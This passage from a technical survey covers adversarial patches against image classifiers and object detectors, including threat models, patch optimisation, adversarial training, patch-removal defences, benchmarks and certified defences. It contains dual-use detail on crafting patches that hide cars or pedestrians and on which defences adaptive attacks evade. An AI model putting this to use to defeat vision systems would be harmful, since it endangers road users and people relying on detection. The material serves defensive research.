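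*Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (2019), which describes a predecessor of CompositionalNet, claims robustness to what it calls "mask attacks" as well as to partial occlusion. The occluder option plausibly gives some robustness, because it limits how far a class's score can fall when something covers part of the object, but it does not stop an adversarial patch from adding evidence for another class. In the five-position example, the true class scores −11 with the occluder option. If a patch over the two occluded positions raised the rival class's log-likelihood at each from −3.9 to 0.4, the rival would score higher, at 3 × (−3.9) + 2 × 0.4 = −10.9. A log-likelihood of 0.4 is possible because these likelihoods are densities, whose logarithms can be positive. The fixed length of the feature vectors limits how much evidence any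 one position can add, but one patch can affect many positions because their receptive fields overlap.

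## Training against worst-case occluders

Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can try many patterns and positions and use whichever works best. Engineers can train the vision system on this worst case in addition to random occlusion, but they first have to specify which occluders the attacker can use.

### Fixing the threat model

Let $M$ be a mask that is 1 at every pixel the attacker may change and 0 elsewhere, and let $p$ be the content the attacker puts there. The attacked image is

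$$x \oplus o = (1-M)\odot x + M \odot p$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The occluder $o$ is the pair $(M, p)$. An engineer defines the attacker's set $O$ by fixing the size, number, shape and position of the covered areas and the pixel values allowed inside them. The attacker's knowledge leaves $O$ unchanged but affects how harmful an occluder they can find in it.

These choices determine whether anyone can measure the worst case exactly. A plain grey square of 50×50 pixels has 175² = 30,625 possible positions in a 224×224 image, and a program can test them all. Two such squares have about 470 million pairs of positions. If the occluder can have any content, a program can't test every possibility even at a single position.

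*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model for cameras that watch traffic from above. The attacker wants their own car to go undetected and may put one printed patch on its roof, but cannot change anything else in the scene. They must design the patch in advance, without the images the camera will later take. One version of the attacker has only the pretrained detector the defender started from, and a stronger version also has the defender's final parameters and knows the defence. Results under this threat model do not apply to an attacker who repaints the whole car.

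### The patch objective

A printed patch has to work at distances and angles that the attacker does not control. Attackers therefore optimise its average effect over many images and many random transformations, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT):

$$p^* = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\; L\big(f_\theta(x \oplus t(p)),\, y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ is the loss, and $t$ is a transformation that sets the patch's position, size, angle and lighting. For example, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (*Vision Transformers*, 2025) rotated their patches by up to 20 degrees, scaled them to between 25% and 125% of their original size, varied the brightness and contrast, and simulated creases in cloth. In a hiding attack on a detector, the attacker minimises the detector's confidence in the object instead of maximising $L$.

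A single patch has to work across all the conditions in the distribution $T$, so a very wide $T$ tends to produce a patch that is weaker in each of them. A defence may then look strong only because the test patch was weak. The best patch also depends on the network's weights $\theta$, so it generally differs between networks and changes whenever training updates the weights.

### Does tolerance of accidental occlusion carry over?

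Lu found that covering fewer than 10% of an image's pixels was enough to fool vision classifiers if the attacker chose the pixels well. The occluders only removed content and had no adversarial pattern. One of his two methods used Grad-CAM, which maps the regions that contributed most to a network's prediction. The other used differential evolution, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps the best. In Naseer and colleagues' test, by contrast, DeiT-S still classified 70% of images correctly with half of the image patches removed at random. The tests differ in other ways, so comparing them gives only a rough indication of how much the choice of pixels matters.

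*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks when natural corruption affected individual image patches, but more vulnerable when the patches were adversarial. Attention can explain both results, because it can ignore a corrupted patch but, as *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) points out, is easily drawn to an adversarial one.

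A transformer can also look safe because the attacker knew little about it. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested ten patches that others had optimised against three older convolutional networks. The patches reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, one of those three, from 76.1% to 29.8%. They had not been optimised against ResNet-50, which fell from 82.7% to 60.9%, or the transformer ViT-B/16, which fell only from 85.1% to 82.7%.

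Cools and colleagues instead optimised patches against the transformers themselves. They fine-tuned four ViT-B/16 models to distinguish people from other objects, then measured how often each model missed a person when a patch was present. This attack success rate was 40% for one model, about 65% for two others and 99.97% for the fourth. The patches covered 30–60% of the image, so ordinary occlusion may have caused some of the errors; testing plain patches of the same size would show how many. The rate also includes people the model would have missed without a patch. One of the models with a rate of about 65% missed 31% of people in a test without patches.

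The model with the lowest rate was trained on a larger image collection than an otherwise similar model with a rate of 66%. Cools and colleagues conclude that more varied pretraining makes a model more resistant. That is plausible, but comparing two models with a single random seed is weak evidence for it.

Training with random patches gives some protection. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on 780 aerial images and measured its average confidence in the cars, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who knew the defence reduced average confidence from 0.96 to 0.14. Putting patches of random noise on the cars during training raised it to 0.25 under attack, still far below the usual detection threshold of 0.5.

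### A minimum over weights of a maximum over occluders

Adversarial training replaces the random occluder with the worst one for the current network:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{o\in O}\; L\big(f_\theta(x\oplus o),\, y\big)$$

Training alternates between searching for an occluder that raises the loss on a training image and updating the weights to lower the loss on the occluded image. Each new search uses the updated weights. When the occluder's content can be chosen freely, training has to use the best occluder that a short search can find. If the search is poor, the network may learn to resist only the occluders that this search tends to produce, and the training loss will underestimate the worst-case loss.

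Because the maximum is inside the expectation, each image can have a different occluder. The attacker in training is therefore at least as strong as one with a universal patch:

$$\max_{o}\, \mathbb{E}\,[L] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{o} L]$$

*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) trains on patches tailored to individual images and cites experiments in which this also improved robustness to universal patches. It optimises each patch's position too, so that training concentrates on where the network is most vulnerable.

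### Training on adversarial rectangles

Most early adversarial training used faint noise spread over the whole image. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that this gave limited protection against stickers and spectacle frames. They proposed training against a rectangle of fixed size that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with strong adversarial noise. They called this the rectangular occlusion attack. For each training image, the program:

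1. slides a plain grey rectangle across the image a few pixels at a time and finds the position with the highest loss;
2. keeps that position and adjusts the pixels inside the rectangle in a series of small steps that raise the loss, a method called projected gradient descent;
3. updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

Finding the worst position with a grey rectangle, then optimising the content only there, is much faster than optimising the content separately at every position. However, the worst position for a grey rectangle may not be the worst for an adversarial one. The search is also still slow, with about 2,000 positions to test in a face photograph 224 pixels wide. A faster version uses the gradient of the loss to choose 30 promising positions and tests only those.

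The table shows results on traffic signs. The rectangles used in training covered about 5% of the image. The attack is Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack, run for 1,000 optimisation steps against each model. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

| Defence | All signs, no attack | Stop signs, no attack | Stop signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
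| None | 98.7% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Training on faint noise | 97.0% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Training on rectangles, full position search | 92.5% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Training on rectangles, faster search | 95.8% | 100% | 84.0% |

The protection also worked against the attack's layout of several small stickers, a shape that was not in the training images. However, the training increased errors on the other signs. With the full search, the error rate on all 16 types of sign without an attack rose from 1.3% to 7.5%.

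The exact accuracies under attack are uncertain because there were only 40 stop signs, so the 6.5-point difference between the two searches amounts to fewer than three signs. Wu and colleagues also reported only the best of several settings for each defence. With the full search, accuracy under attack was 85% after training with 7 content steps, 79% with 20, 90.5% with 30 and 88.5% with 50. The lack of a clear trend suggests that some of the variation is chance.

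In a second test, a network had to recognise ten people from photographs with a universal patch at random positions. The training rectangles covered about 10% of the image.

| Share of image the patch covers | No defence | Training on faint noise | Training on rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 98.7% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 28.9% | 97.2% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 81.2% |
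| 25% | 5.8% | 19.0% | 24.2% |

Training on rectangles protected against patches somewhat larger than the rectangles, but almost none of this protection remained at a patch size of 25%. Training on faint noise made the network more vulnerable to the smallest patch than it was with no defence, so training against the wrong threat model can do harm. The test attacker was weaker than the training attacker in one respect, because it did not choose the patch's position. Wu and colleagues also simulated every attack digitally.

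### From classifiers to detectors

This training needs much more computation for detectors, because every object in a photograph may carry a patch. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimate that applying the method of Wu and colleagues to $n$ objects takes $n(t+k)$ passes through the network for each update, where $t$ is the number of positions tested and $k$ is the number of steps used to optimize the patch's content. With 10 objects, 30 positions and 50 steps, that is 800 passes.

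Patch-based composite adversarial training (PBCAT) chooses half of the objects at random and places a square near the centre of each one's box, varying the position so that the detector cannot infer the box's location from the square. For a person in a 100 × 200 pixel box, the square is about 63 pixels wide. PBCAT divides the square into 64 cells, keeps the 32 where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels, and changes those pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range. It also adds noise to the whole image, limited to 4 of the 255 brightness levels. It needs only one backward pass to compute the gradients for updating both the weights and the perturbations. It uses each batch of images eight times in a row, so the perturbations improve as the weights change.

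The next table gives Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 for detecting people. The patch attack used real photographs, and the two clothing-texture attacks used computer-generated people. AdvCaT is a texture that resembles ordinary camouflage. In each case the attacker optimised the pattern against the model under test.

| Training | Photographs, no attack | Patch | Generated people, no attack | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
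|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint noise | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT had not used either texture in training, and its success depended on more than the square patches. When Li and colleagues trained with plain square patches only, AP was 35.4% under the patch attack and below 2% under each texture, which was no real improvement on ordinary training. Adding the faint noise raised AP to 72.8% for the patch, 24.9% for AdvTexture and 19.5% for AdvCaT. The rest of the improvement came from choosing cells by their gradient. Li and colleagues suggest that the noise helps because it covers the whole image, as a texture may cover a whole person, without destroying the information the detector needs.

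The protection against unseen textures is sensitive to the design. Treating each pixel as its own cell reduced AP under AdvTexture to 20.4%. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT reached 56.8% under AdvCaT but only 16.8% under AdvTexture. Li and colleagues recommend the settings that did best overall on these same attacks, so a new texture could lower AP further.

Clean AP fell by 0.8 points on photographs and rose by 6.1 points on generated people. Both figures are for people only, so they are weak evidence about the other 79 classes that the detector learned. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for faint noise. It also started from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet, which adds to the total compute. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO detectors because no such starting network was available for them.

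### Why a fixed stock of patches is weaker

Training on a fixed set of adversarial patches is simpler than searching for new ones throughout training, but it can leave a detector vulnerable to patches outside the set. Suppose a detector's loss is 2.0 with a striped patch and 1.8 with a dotted one, so an attacker's search finds the stripes. Training on a fixed set of striped patches lowers the loss with stripes to 0.2 but leaves the loss with dots at 1.8. The detector now looks robust when tested on that set, but an attacker who searches again will find the dots. A search repeated during training would have switched to dots as soon as the loss with stripes fell below 1.8.

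Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested repeated adversarial training on YOLOv10 detecting people. They optimised patches against the detector, trained a detector on those patches, optimised new patches against that detector, and continued for five rounds. On the original detector, grey patches lowered average precision (AP), averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, from 0.59 to 0.52 by hiding part of each person. When each round used only one new patch, adversarial patches lowered the detectors' AP by another 0.10 on average.

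With three new patches per round, the detectors resisted new attacks better, but each did worse against the previous round's patches than the detector trained on them had done. Keeping all the earlier patches in training solved this. Even then, freshly optimised patches reduced AP more than grey patches did, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. Adversarial training hardly affected AP without patches, which stayed at 0.58 or 0.59.

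Re-optimising is slow because a universal patch has to work on many images. Each one took Bayer and colleagues about 3.5 hours on one graphics card, so making three in each of five rounds takes about 52 hours, in addition to training the detectors. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) attributes the problem to the network's weights, which determine the best universal patch and keep changing during training. As a compromise, *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021) proposes keeping a collection of patches and adapting them while the network trains, so that each search has a good starting point. The method uses large steps for some patches, to explore new patterns, and small steps for others, to refine existing ones.

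### When there are few training images

Adversarial training can fail if there is little data. Wang and colleagues tried it on their 780 aerial images and found it highly unstable, with bad results in every test. They went back to patches of random noise and, for part of the training, blackened everything outside the cars' bounding boxes. Training on black backgrounds made the detector more robust, but it also learned to report objects wherever the image was not black. A final training phase that included the original images corrected this.

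The resulting detector had an average confidence of 0.62 when the attacker knew the defence, compared with 0.14 after ordinary fine-tuning. Its confidence without an attack fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.92. When Wang and colleagues varied the attack, the strongest version lowered the 0.62 to 0.48, just below the detection threshold. That version differed from the original only in starting from a random pattern, so a more thorough search might find a more damaging patch.

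The results also show that AP can stay high when a hiding attack succeeds. Under attack, the ordinarily fine-tuned detector still had an AP of 0.95, even though its average confidence was only 0.14. AP depends on how the boxes rank by confidence, and most cars still ranked above the false detections. But a traffic camera that reports only boxes with a confidence above 0.5 would have missed most of those cars, so engineers should also measure recall at the threshold they intend to use.

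## Detecting and removing adversarial patches

Adversarial training changes the network, so engineers have to repeat it for every new model. A defence can instead remove the patch from the image and leave the network alone, much as OASIC painted rubble and vegetation grey before classifying a car. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PatchZero*, rely on the observation that adversarial patches tend to be highly textured and unlike natural images. Most defences of this kind have four steps:

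1. A program scores each pixel or region by how much it resembles a patch.
2. It marks everything above a threshold, which gives an estimated mask $\hat M$.
3. It replaces the marked pixels with a filling $r$, such as plain black or inpainted content.
4. The unchanged classifier or detector processes the result.

If $x'$ is the attacked image, the model receives

$$\hat x = (1-\hat M)\odot x' + \hat M \odot r$$

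If $\hat M$ misses the patch, the attack proceeds. If it covers a real object, the defence hides that object from the model. Zheng and colleagues found that filling the masked region with black generally works, so most of the difficulty is in finding the patch.

### Gradients and entropy

The method in *Local Gradients Smoothing* (LGS, 2018) searches for abrupt changes in brightness. It measures the change at each pixel, rescales the results to between 0 and 1, and divides the image into overlapping blocks. It does not alter blocks with little change. In the others, it multiplies each pixel by $1-\lambda g$, where $g$ is the rescaled change, $\lambda$ sets the strength, and $\lambda g$ is capped at 1. With $\lambda = 2.3$, a pixel with $g = 0.2$ keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with $g$ above 0.43 turns black.

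On ImageNet, a patch covering 4% of the image reduced the accuracy of Inception v3, a convolutional network, to 0.78%. LGS raised it to 69.37% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.61% to 71.05%. With $\lambda = 1.5$, clean accuracy rose to 72.72%, but accuracy under attack fell to 55.67%.

The attacker in those tests did not account for LGS. *Local Gradients Smoothing* also reports an adaptive attack that succeeded on 18% of images, but that attack ignored the smoothing step when computing gradients. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) included the step in the gradients. ResNet-50 with LGS then classified at most 1.0% of attacked images correctly, so a patch evidently does not need strong contrast to work.

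Jedi, a defence from 2023, uses entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values in a small window are. If a share $p_k$ of the pixels have value $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Jedi marks windows with high entropy, uses an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it) to complete the marked area, and then restores the image there. Entropy rises with the variety of pixel values, from 0 bits for 16 identical pixels to 4 bits for 16 different ones. A gentle ramp through 16 shades has high entropy despite its weak gradients, while a black and white checkerboard has very strong gradients but only 1 bit of entropy. Jedi can therefore still detect a patch that has been smoothed to evade LGS. Foliage and lettering can also have high entropy, so the threshold has to separate patches from ordinary detail.

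### Networks trained to find patches

A network can learn what patches look like from examples. SAC ("segment and complete") trains a segmentation network to label each pixel as patch or not patch. The training examples include patches optimised against the segmentation network. SAC then extends the marked pixels to a complete patch shape, in case the network missed part of the patch, and erases everything inside that shape.

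NAPGuard trains a detector to draw boxes around patches, with extra training to align features so that it also finds patches that resemble ordinary pictures. Adyolo, an earlier method, also detects patches as objects. It alternates between optimising new patches and training the detector on them, like the adversarial training in the previous section. All of these networks may miss patches that look unlike their training examples.

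### Regions that do not fit the image

Other defences search for content that does not belong in the image, so they need no examples of patches. PAD uses two signs that a region came from somewhere else: its content has little to do with its surroundings, and compression affects it differently from the rest of the image. SAM, a large general-purpose segmentation model, then outlines the suspicious regions.

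NutNet uses a generative model of ordinary images. The model reconstructs familiar content well but patches badly, so NutNet can flag pixels whose reconstruction error $\lVert x'_i - R(x')_i\rVert$ is large, where $x'$ is the input image, $R$ is the model and $i$ indexes pixels. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Guided by text, it locates the patch and then replaces it with plausible content.

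### The APDE benchmark

Papers on these defences used different attacks and patch placements, so their results were hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested 11 defences on one task, detecting people. They used 13 attacks against 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, and pasted them into photographs from two standard collections. The resulting Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) dataset has 94,000 images, compared with 9,266 and 1,011 in two earlier datasets.

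The table covers the nine defences without proofs, tested on hiding attacks optimised against the detector but not the defence. The lowest AP is the worst result across combinations of detector and attack.

| Defence | Signal | Mean person AP@0.5 | Lowest AP@0.5 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74% | – | – |
| NutNet | Reconstruction error | 76.53% | 55.79% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Unrelated content, compression | 76.12% | 40.99% | about 30 s |
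| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.94% | 46.93% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | Image gradients | 71.58% | 29.55% | 0.83 s |
| Adyolo | Trained patch detector | 63.12% | 26.59% | 0.06 s |
| SAC | Trained segmentation | 60.88% | 20.62% | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | Entropy | 58.85% | 18.96% | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | Unusually strong internal activations | 56.71% | 6.43% | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.23% | 11.98% | 12.2 s |

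The top three defences are within 1 point of each other on average, but NutNet has the best worst-case result and is more than 400 times as fast as PAD. PAD takes 30 seconds to process one image, in which time a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 400 metres. LGS, the oldest method in the table, beat five newer ones, but the attacker here did nothing to avoid it.

The average also obscures cases where a defence made detection worse. YOLOv7 was the hardest detector to fool, with an AP of 65.14% under attack and no defence. NutNet lowered this to 63.66% and DIFFender to 56.53%, while NAPGuard raised it to 77.74%. If a detector already withstands many patches, a defence has less accuracy to restore and can easily reduce it instead.

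### Why an accurate mask does not ensure a correct detection

Some earlier evaluations scored defences only by how accurately they located the patch. Zheng and colleagues measured this accuracy on masks, using the same overlap score that AP@0.5 uses for boxes. NAPGuard located patches by far the most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them.

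Overlap scores can be only weakly related to detection accuracy. Against the T-SEA attack, SAC and PAD had similar overlap scores, 21.2% and 23.9%, but detection AP was 48.8% with SAC and 73.6% with PAD. SAC tends to mark too little and PAD too much. The overlap score counts every wrong pixel equally, but the effect on detection depends on which pixels are wrong. For a patch of 100 pixels, a mask that covers only 60 of them scores 60% but leaves 40 adversarial pixels in the image. A mask that covers the whole patch and 300 pixels of wall scores 25%, yet it removes the attack without hiding anything the detector needs. If those 300 pixels were a person's head and shoulders, the score would still be 25%, but the detector might miss the person.

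Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *STRAP-ViT* that altering about half of a patch was enough to defend against the attacks they tried, though an attacker who expected this could optimise the patch to survive it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, defences located larger patches more accurately, but person detection after removal was worse. One likely reason is that even a perfectly erased large patch leaves a large hole in the image of the person.

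### Naturalistic patches and retraining

Some attackers use an image generator to make naturalistic patches, which look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. The next table shows how many AP points each defence added under one conventional attack and two naturalistic ones.

| Attack | AP without defence | SAC | Adyolo | DIFFender | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
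| T-SEA (conventional) | 36.57% | +12.22 | +19.73 | +11.01 | +42.64 | +31.46 | +36.98 |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 73.48% | −0.01 | +2.00 | −5.97 | +7.78 | +7.02 | +9.67 |
| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 71.23% | +0.19 | +0.93 | +0.85 | +2.78 | +10.09 | +13.36 |

Part of the difference arises because naturalistic patches are weaker attacks and leave less to recover. But SAC also missed them, since its masks had an overlap score of 0.07% with the GNAP patches.

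Earlier researchers had attributed this to fine detail, which they believed was greater in conventional patches than in their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between conventional and naturalistic patches. They did find a difference in the features that a standard network computes from them: conventional patches had similar features to one another, while naturalistic patches had features further from that group. A defence that has learned one kind of patch may therefore fail on the other.

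Retraining supports this explanation. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on part of APDE and raised AP by an average of 15.09 points over seven attacks. Two of the attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, were absent from the new training images. The average gain, calculated from the published results, was 9.6 points on the five attacks in the training images and 28.7 on the two absent ones, where the original defences did especially badly. The gains on unfamiliar patches were uneven. Under AdvCloak, SAC's AP rose from 4.17% to 71.29%, but Adyolo's rose only from 18.29% to 22.36%. A broad training set helps with new patches, but engineers can't rely on it to help with any particular one.

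### Printed patches and the cost of a false alarm

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 of the patches and took 540 frames with a phone, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, five light levels and angles from −90 to 90 degrees. The attacks weakened in brighter light and with distance, with AP rising from about 60% to 85% as distance increased. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on, where AP was 30–50% lower than at other angles. Defences that had done well on pasted patches generally did well on the printed ones too.

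PAD was the exception. It removed the patches but often also marked people as patches, so the detector missed those people, and many other defences overtook it. PAD could have been less reliable because a camera records a printed patch and its surroundings in the same exposure, so the difference in compression between them may largely disappear.

Such false alarms can cause more misses than the defence prevents, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians without a patch and 30% of those with one. A defence raises recall on patched pedestrians to 80%, but erases 3% of the unpatched pedestrians whom the detector would have found. Recall on unpatched pedestrians then falls to 0.97 × 90% = 87.3%. If 10 of 10,000 pedestrians carry a patch, the defence prevents 5 misses and causes about 270. It reduces total misses only if more than about 5% of pedestrians carry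 patches.

This calculation treats attacks as random, but an attacker chooses the moment, and one planned miss, for example at a guarded entrance, may matter more than many accidental ones. For a car, which must avoid every pedestrian, the 270 extra misses would be unacceptable. A tester should therefore measure how often a defence removes real objects from unattacked images, especially objects with bold patterns.

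*On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) proposed an early defence with the same weakness. The defence finds the most salient region, the one with the most influence on the network's output, and removes it by inpainting. This region is usually the patch in an attacked image, but it is the object in an ordinary one. When *Local Gradients Smoothing* tested the defence on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, accuracy was lower without an attack (52.77%) than with a patch covering 2% of the image (67.70%).

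### Several patches, certified detectors and adaptive attacks

A defence that erases only one region can fail if the attacker uses several patches. *SpaNN* (2025) proposes detecting them by applying a series of thresholds to the network's first-layer activations and clustering what remains. The amount of computation does not depend on the expected number of patches.

Zheng and colleagues tested defences against one to three T-SEA patches at a time, including two certified detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, whose proofs rely on strict assumptions about the number and size of patches. With one patch, YOLOv3's AP was 32.20% without a defence, 87.42% with NutNet, 69.16% with ObjectSeeker and 68.50% with DetectorGuard. With two patches, AP fell to 84.04% with NutNet and hardly changed with the certified detectors. With three, it was 82.09% with NutNet, but Zheng and colleagues give no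 results for the certified detectors. The computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

This comparison uses one known attack, which favours NutNet, because a proof also covers attacks that nobody has tried. When Zheng and colleagues attacked the defences with full knowledge of how they worked, most became much less effective. SAC was easy to bypass. PAD lost little, which they attribute to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through SAM, but that difficulty alone does not make a defence robust. DIFFender held up better than NutNet because its diffusion model uses random noise. Smoother patches got past LGS, as expected. Jedi and Zmask were harder to evade because lowering a patch's entropy or the internal activations it causes also weakened the attack.

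### Limiting the patch inside the network

Another approach, suggested by Zmask's signal, is to limit a patch's effect on the network's features without erasing any pixels. Many convolutional networks average the feature vectors from all positions before choosing a class. A small patch strongly affects only a few positions, so it can change the average only if the vectors there are very long. Yu and colleagues estimated that the patch's largest change to any vector should be at least 2.2 times the average vector length in the unattacked image, and this held for 99.2% of the images they tested.

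Their defence, feature norm clipping, shortens long vectors at several layers. If $f_{ij}$ is the vector at position $(i,j)$ and $m$ the average length of all vectors in that layer, the layer passes on

$$g_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij}}{\lVert f_{ij}\rVert}\,\min\left(\lVert f_{ij}\rVert,\ \alpha m\right)$$

This resembles the Huber loss, since each position keeps its influence but only up to a limit. In the stop sign example from the beginning of the report, 16 windows gave 5 points each to "stop sign" and 4 windows under the adversarial sticker gave 30 each to "speed limit". The average over all 100 windows is 2 points, so with $\alpha = 1.1$ no window may give more than 2.2. "Stop sign" now averages 0.35 points per window and "speed limit" 0.09. For "speed limit" to score higher, the sticker would have to cover more windows than the visible part of the sign does.

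Yu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew about the clipping and optimised the patch through it. Clipping raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under attack from 0.3% to about 60%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 73.3%. It added about 5% to the computation and required adjusting some stored averages, but no other retraining. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 54.7% with clipping, 46.9% with Wu and colleagues' training on adversarial rectangles, and 68.0% with both. Clipping can fail when the object produces weak features, as with a plain pool of chocolate sauce.

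Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, use a median filter instead. A vector median treats each pixel's colour as a vector and replaces it with the vector closest overall to those around it:

$$\hat x_i = \arg\min_z \sum_{j\in W(i)} w_{ij}\,\lVert z - x_j\rVert$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is larger for neighbours that are nearby, similar in colour, or important according to the network's attention. The program computes this for windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, then averages the three results, giving more weight to those that fit their surroundings well. A vision transformer then classifies many partial views of the filtered image, and the program combines the answers.

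With four patches, each covering 1% of an ImageNet photograph, Filtered-ViT reached 46.3% accuracy, compared with 31.2% for a similar system without the filter. This result is hard to interpret because reported clean accuracy also fell, from 85.1% with one patch to 79.8% with four, although accuracy on unattacked images should not depend on the number of patches. Khanal and colleagues did not report an attack adapted to the filter. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 1% patch is about 22 pixels across, so a 7-pixel window near the patch's centre contains only patch pixels. The filter can blur the pattern there but can't replace it with the true background, because a median fails when most values are outliers.

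The Filtered-ViT paper also tests the filter on two medical images with accidental disturbances. An ordinary transformer mistook a pacemaker for a lung mass in 74% of trials, and Filtered-ViT did so in 36%. For a scanner artefact that resembled small bleeds in the brain, the error rates were 85% and 58%. Two images are too few to establish a benefit, and Filtered-ViT's error rates are still high.

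STRAP-ViT compares the distribution of values in each of a transformer's tokens with a reference from clean images, then scrambles the 2 to 8 most unusual tokens. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that this raised accuracy under a patch attack from 3.6% to 78.8%, and that accuracy under their own adaptive attack was at most 15 points below clean accuracy. These results need independent confirmation because one published accuracy is 100.3%, and the figures for attacks with two, three and four patches are identical to those for three single-patch tests with a different attack.

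### Patches that are hard to see

In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) tested whether a patch has to be conspicuous. Their attack places the patch where the classifier is sensitive and the image has enough texture to hide changes. It then limits visible changes and keeps each pixel's basic colour. In a study, 28 people with a background in machine learning picked out the altered image in only 4.2% of pairs.

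The table gives attack success rates on ResNet-50, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier labelled the image "toaster". The attacker did not adapt the patches to the defences. "Faint patch" means a square in which each pixel may change by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. Jujutsu and DiffPAD are further defences that locate a patch and restore the image.

| Defence | Brown and colleagues' patch | Faint patch | IAP |
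|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| SAC | 2.7% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Hayes's defence | 1.4% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

Jujutsu stopped all of the conspicuous patches but almost none of the others. The faint patches got past most of these defences even though participants spotted them in 94.5% of pairs. Defences that search for the region with the most influence on the model's answer have particular trouble with IAP, because the point of highest attention was outside the patch in about 70% of its images.

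The patches covered 14% of the image, several times as much as in most of the classifier tests above. Dutta and Zhang optimised each patch for a single photograph, which suits an attacker who can edit a file before uploading it, for example to a face recognition service. This is harder with a camera whose view keeps changing, although printed versions succeeded in 70% of cases in a small test. Feature norm clipping does not depend on how a patch looks, and in Yu and colleagues' experiments it kept accuracy at 50.6% against patches made for a single image. But those patches covered only 5% of the image, and Dutta and Zhang did not test clipping against IAP.

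## Certified defences that mask every possible patch position

A masking defence covers every possible patch position, one at a time, rather than searching for the patch. If it combines the model's answers for the masked versions of an image in the right way, engineers can prove for particular images that no patch of a given size will change the final answer.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof about one image. Let $D$ be the defended classifier, $x$ an unattacked image with the correct label $y$, and $O$ the set of occluders in the threat model. The certificate establishes that

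$$D(x \oplus o) = y \quad \text{for every } o \in O$$

In most of this work, $O$ contains every square patch up to a stated size, at any position and with any content. The attacker may know the defence and all the model's parameters, but cannot change any pixel outside the square. The proof does not cover a larger patch, a second patch or an adversarial texture.

Certified robust accuracy is the share of labelled test images that have such a proof. It is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, because the proof can fail even when no harmful patch exists. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, point out that the check needs the correct label. Engineers can therefore run it on a test set to estimate how robust a system will be, but it does not guarantee the answer on a new image.

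### Counting the votes a patch can reach

One way to prove robustness is to limit how much of the network's evidence a patch can affect. Ordinary networks have no useful limit. ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 pixels, according to *DetectorGuard* (2021), so in an image 224 pixels wide even a small patch can affect every unit in the last layer. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets have receptive fields of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels.

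Suppose that a BagNet has 17-pixel windows spaced 8 pixels apart, and each window casts one vote for a class. Along one axis, a patch 32 pixels wide touches at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{32 + 17 - 1}{8} \right\rceil = 6$$

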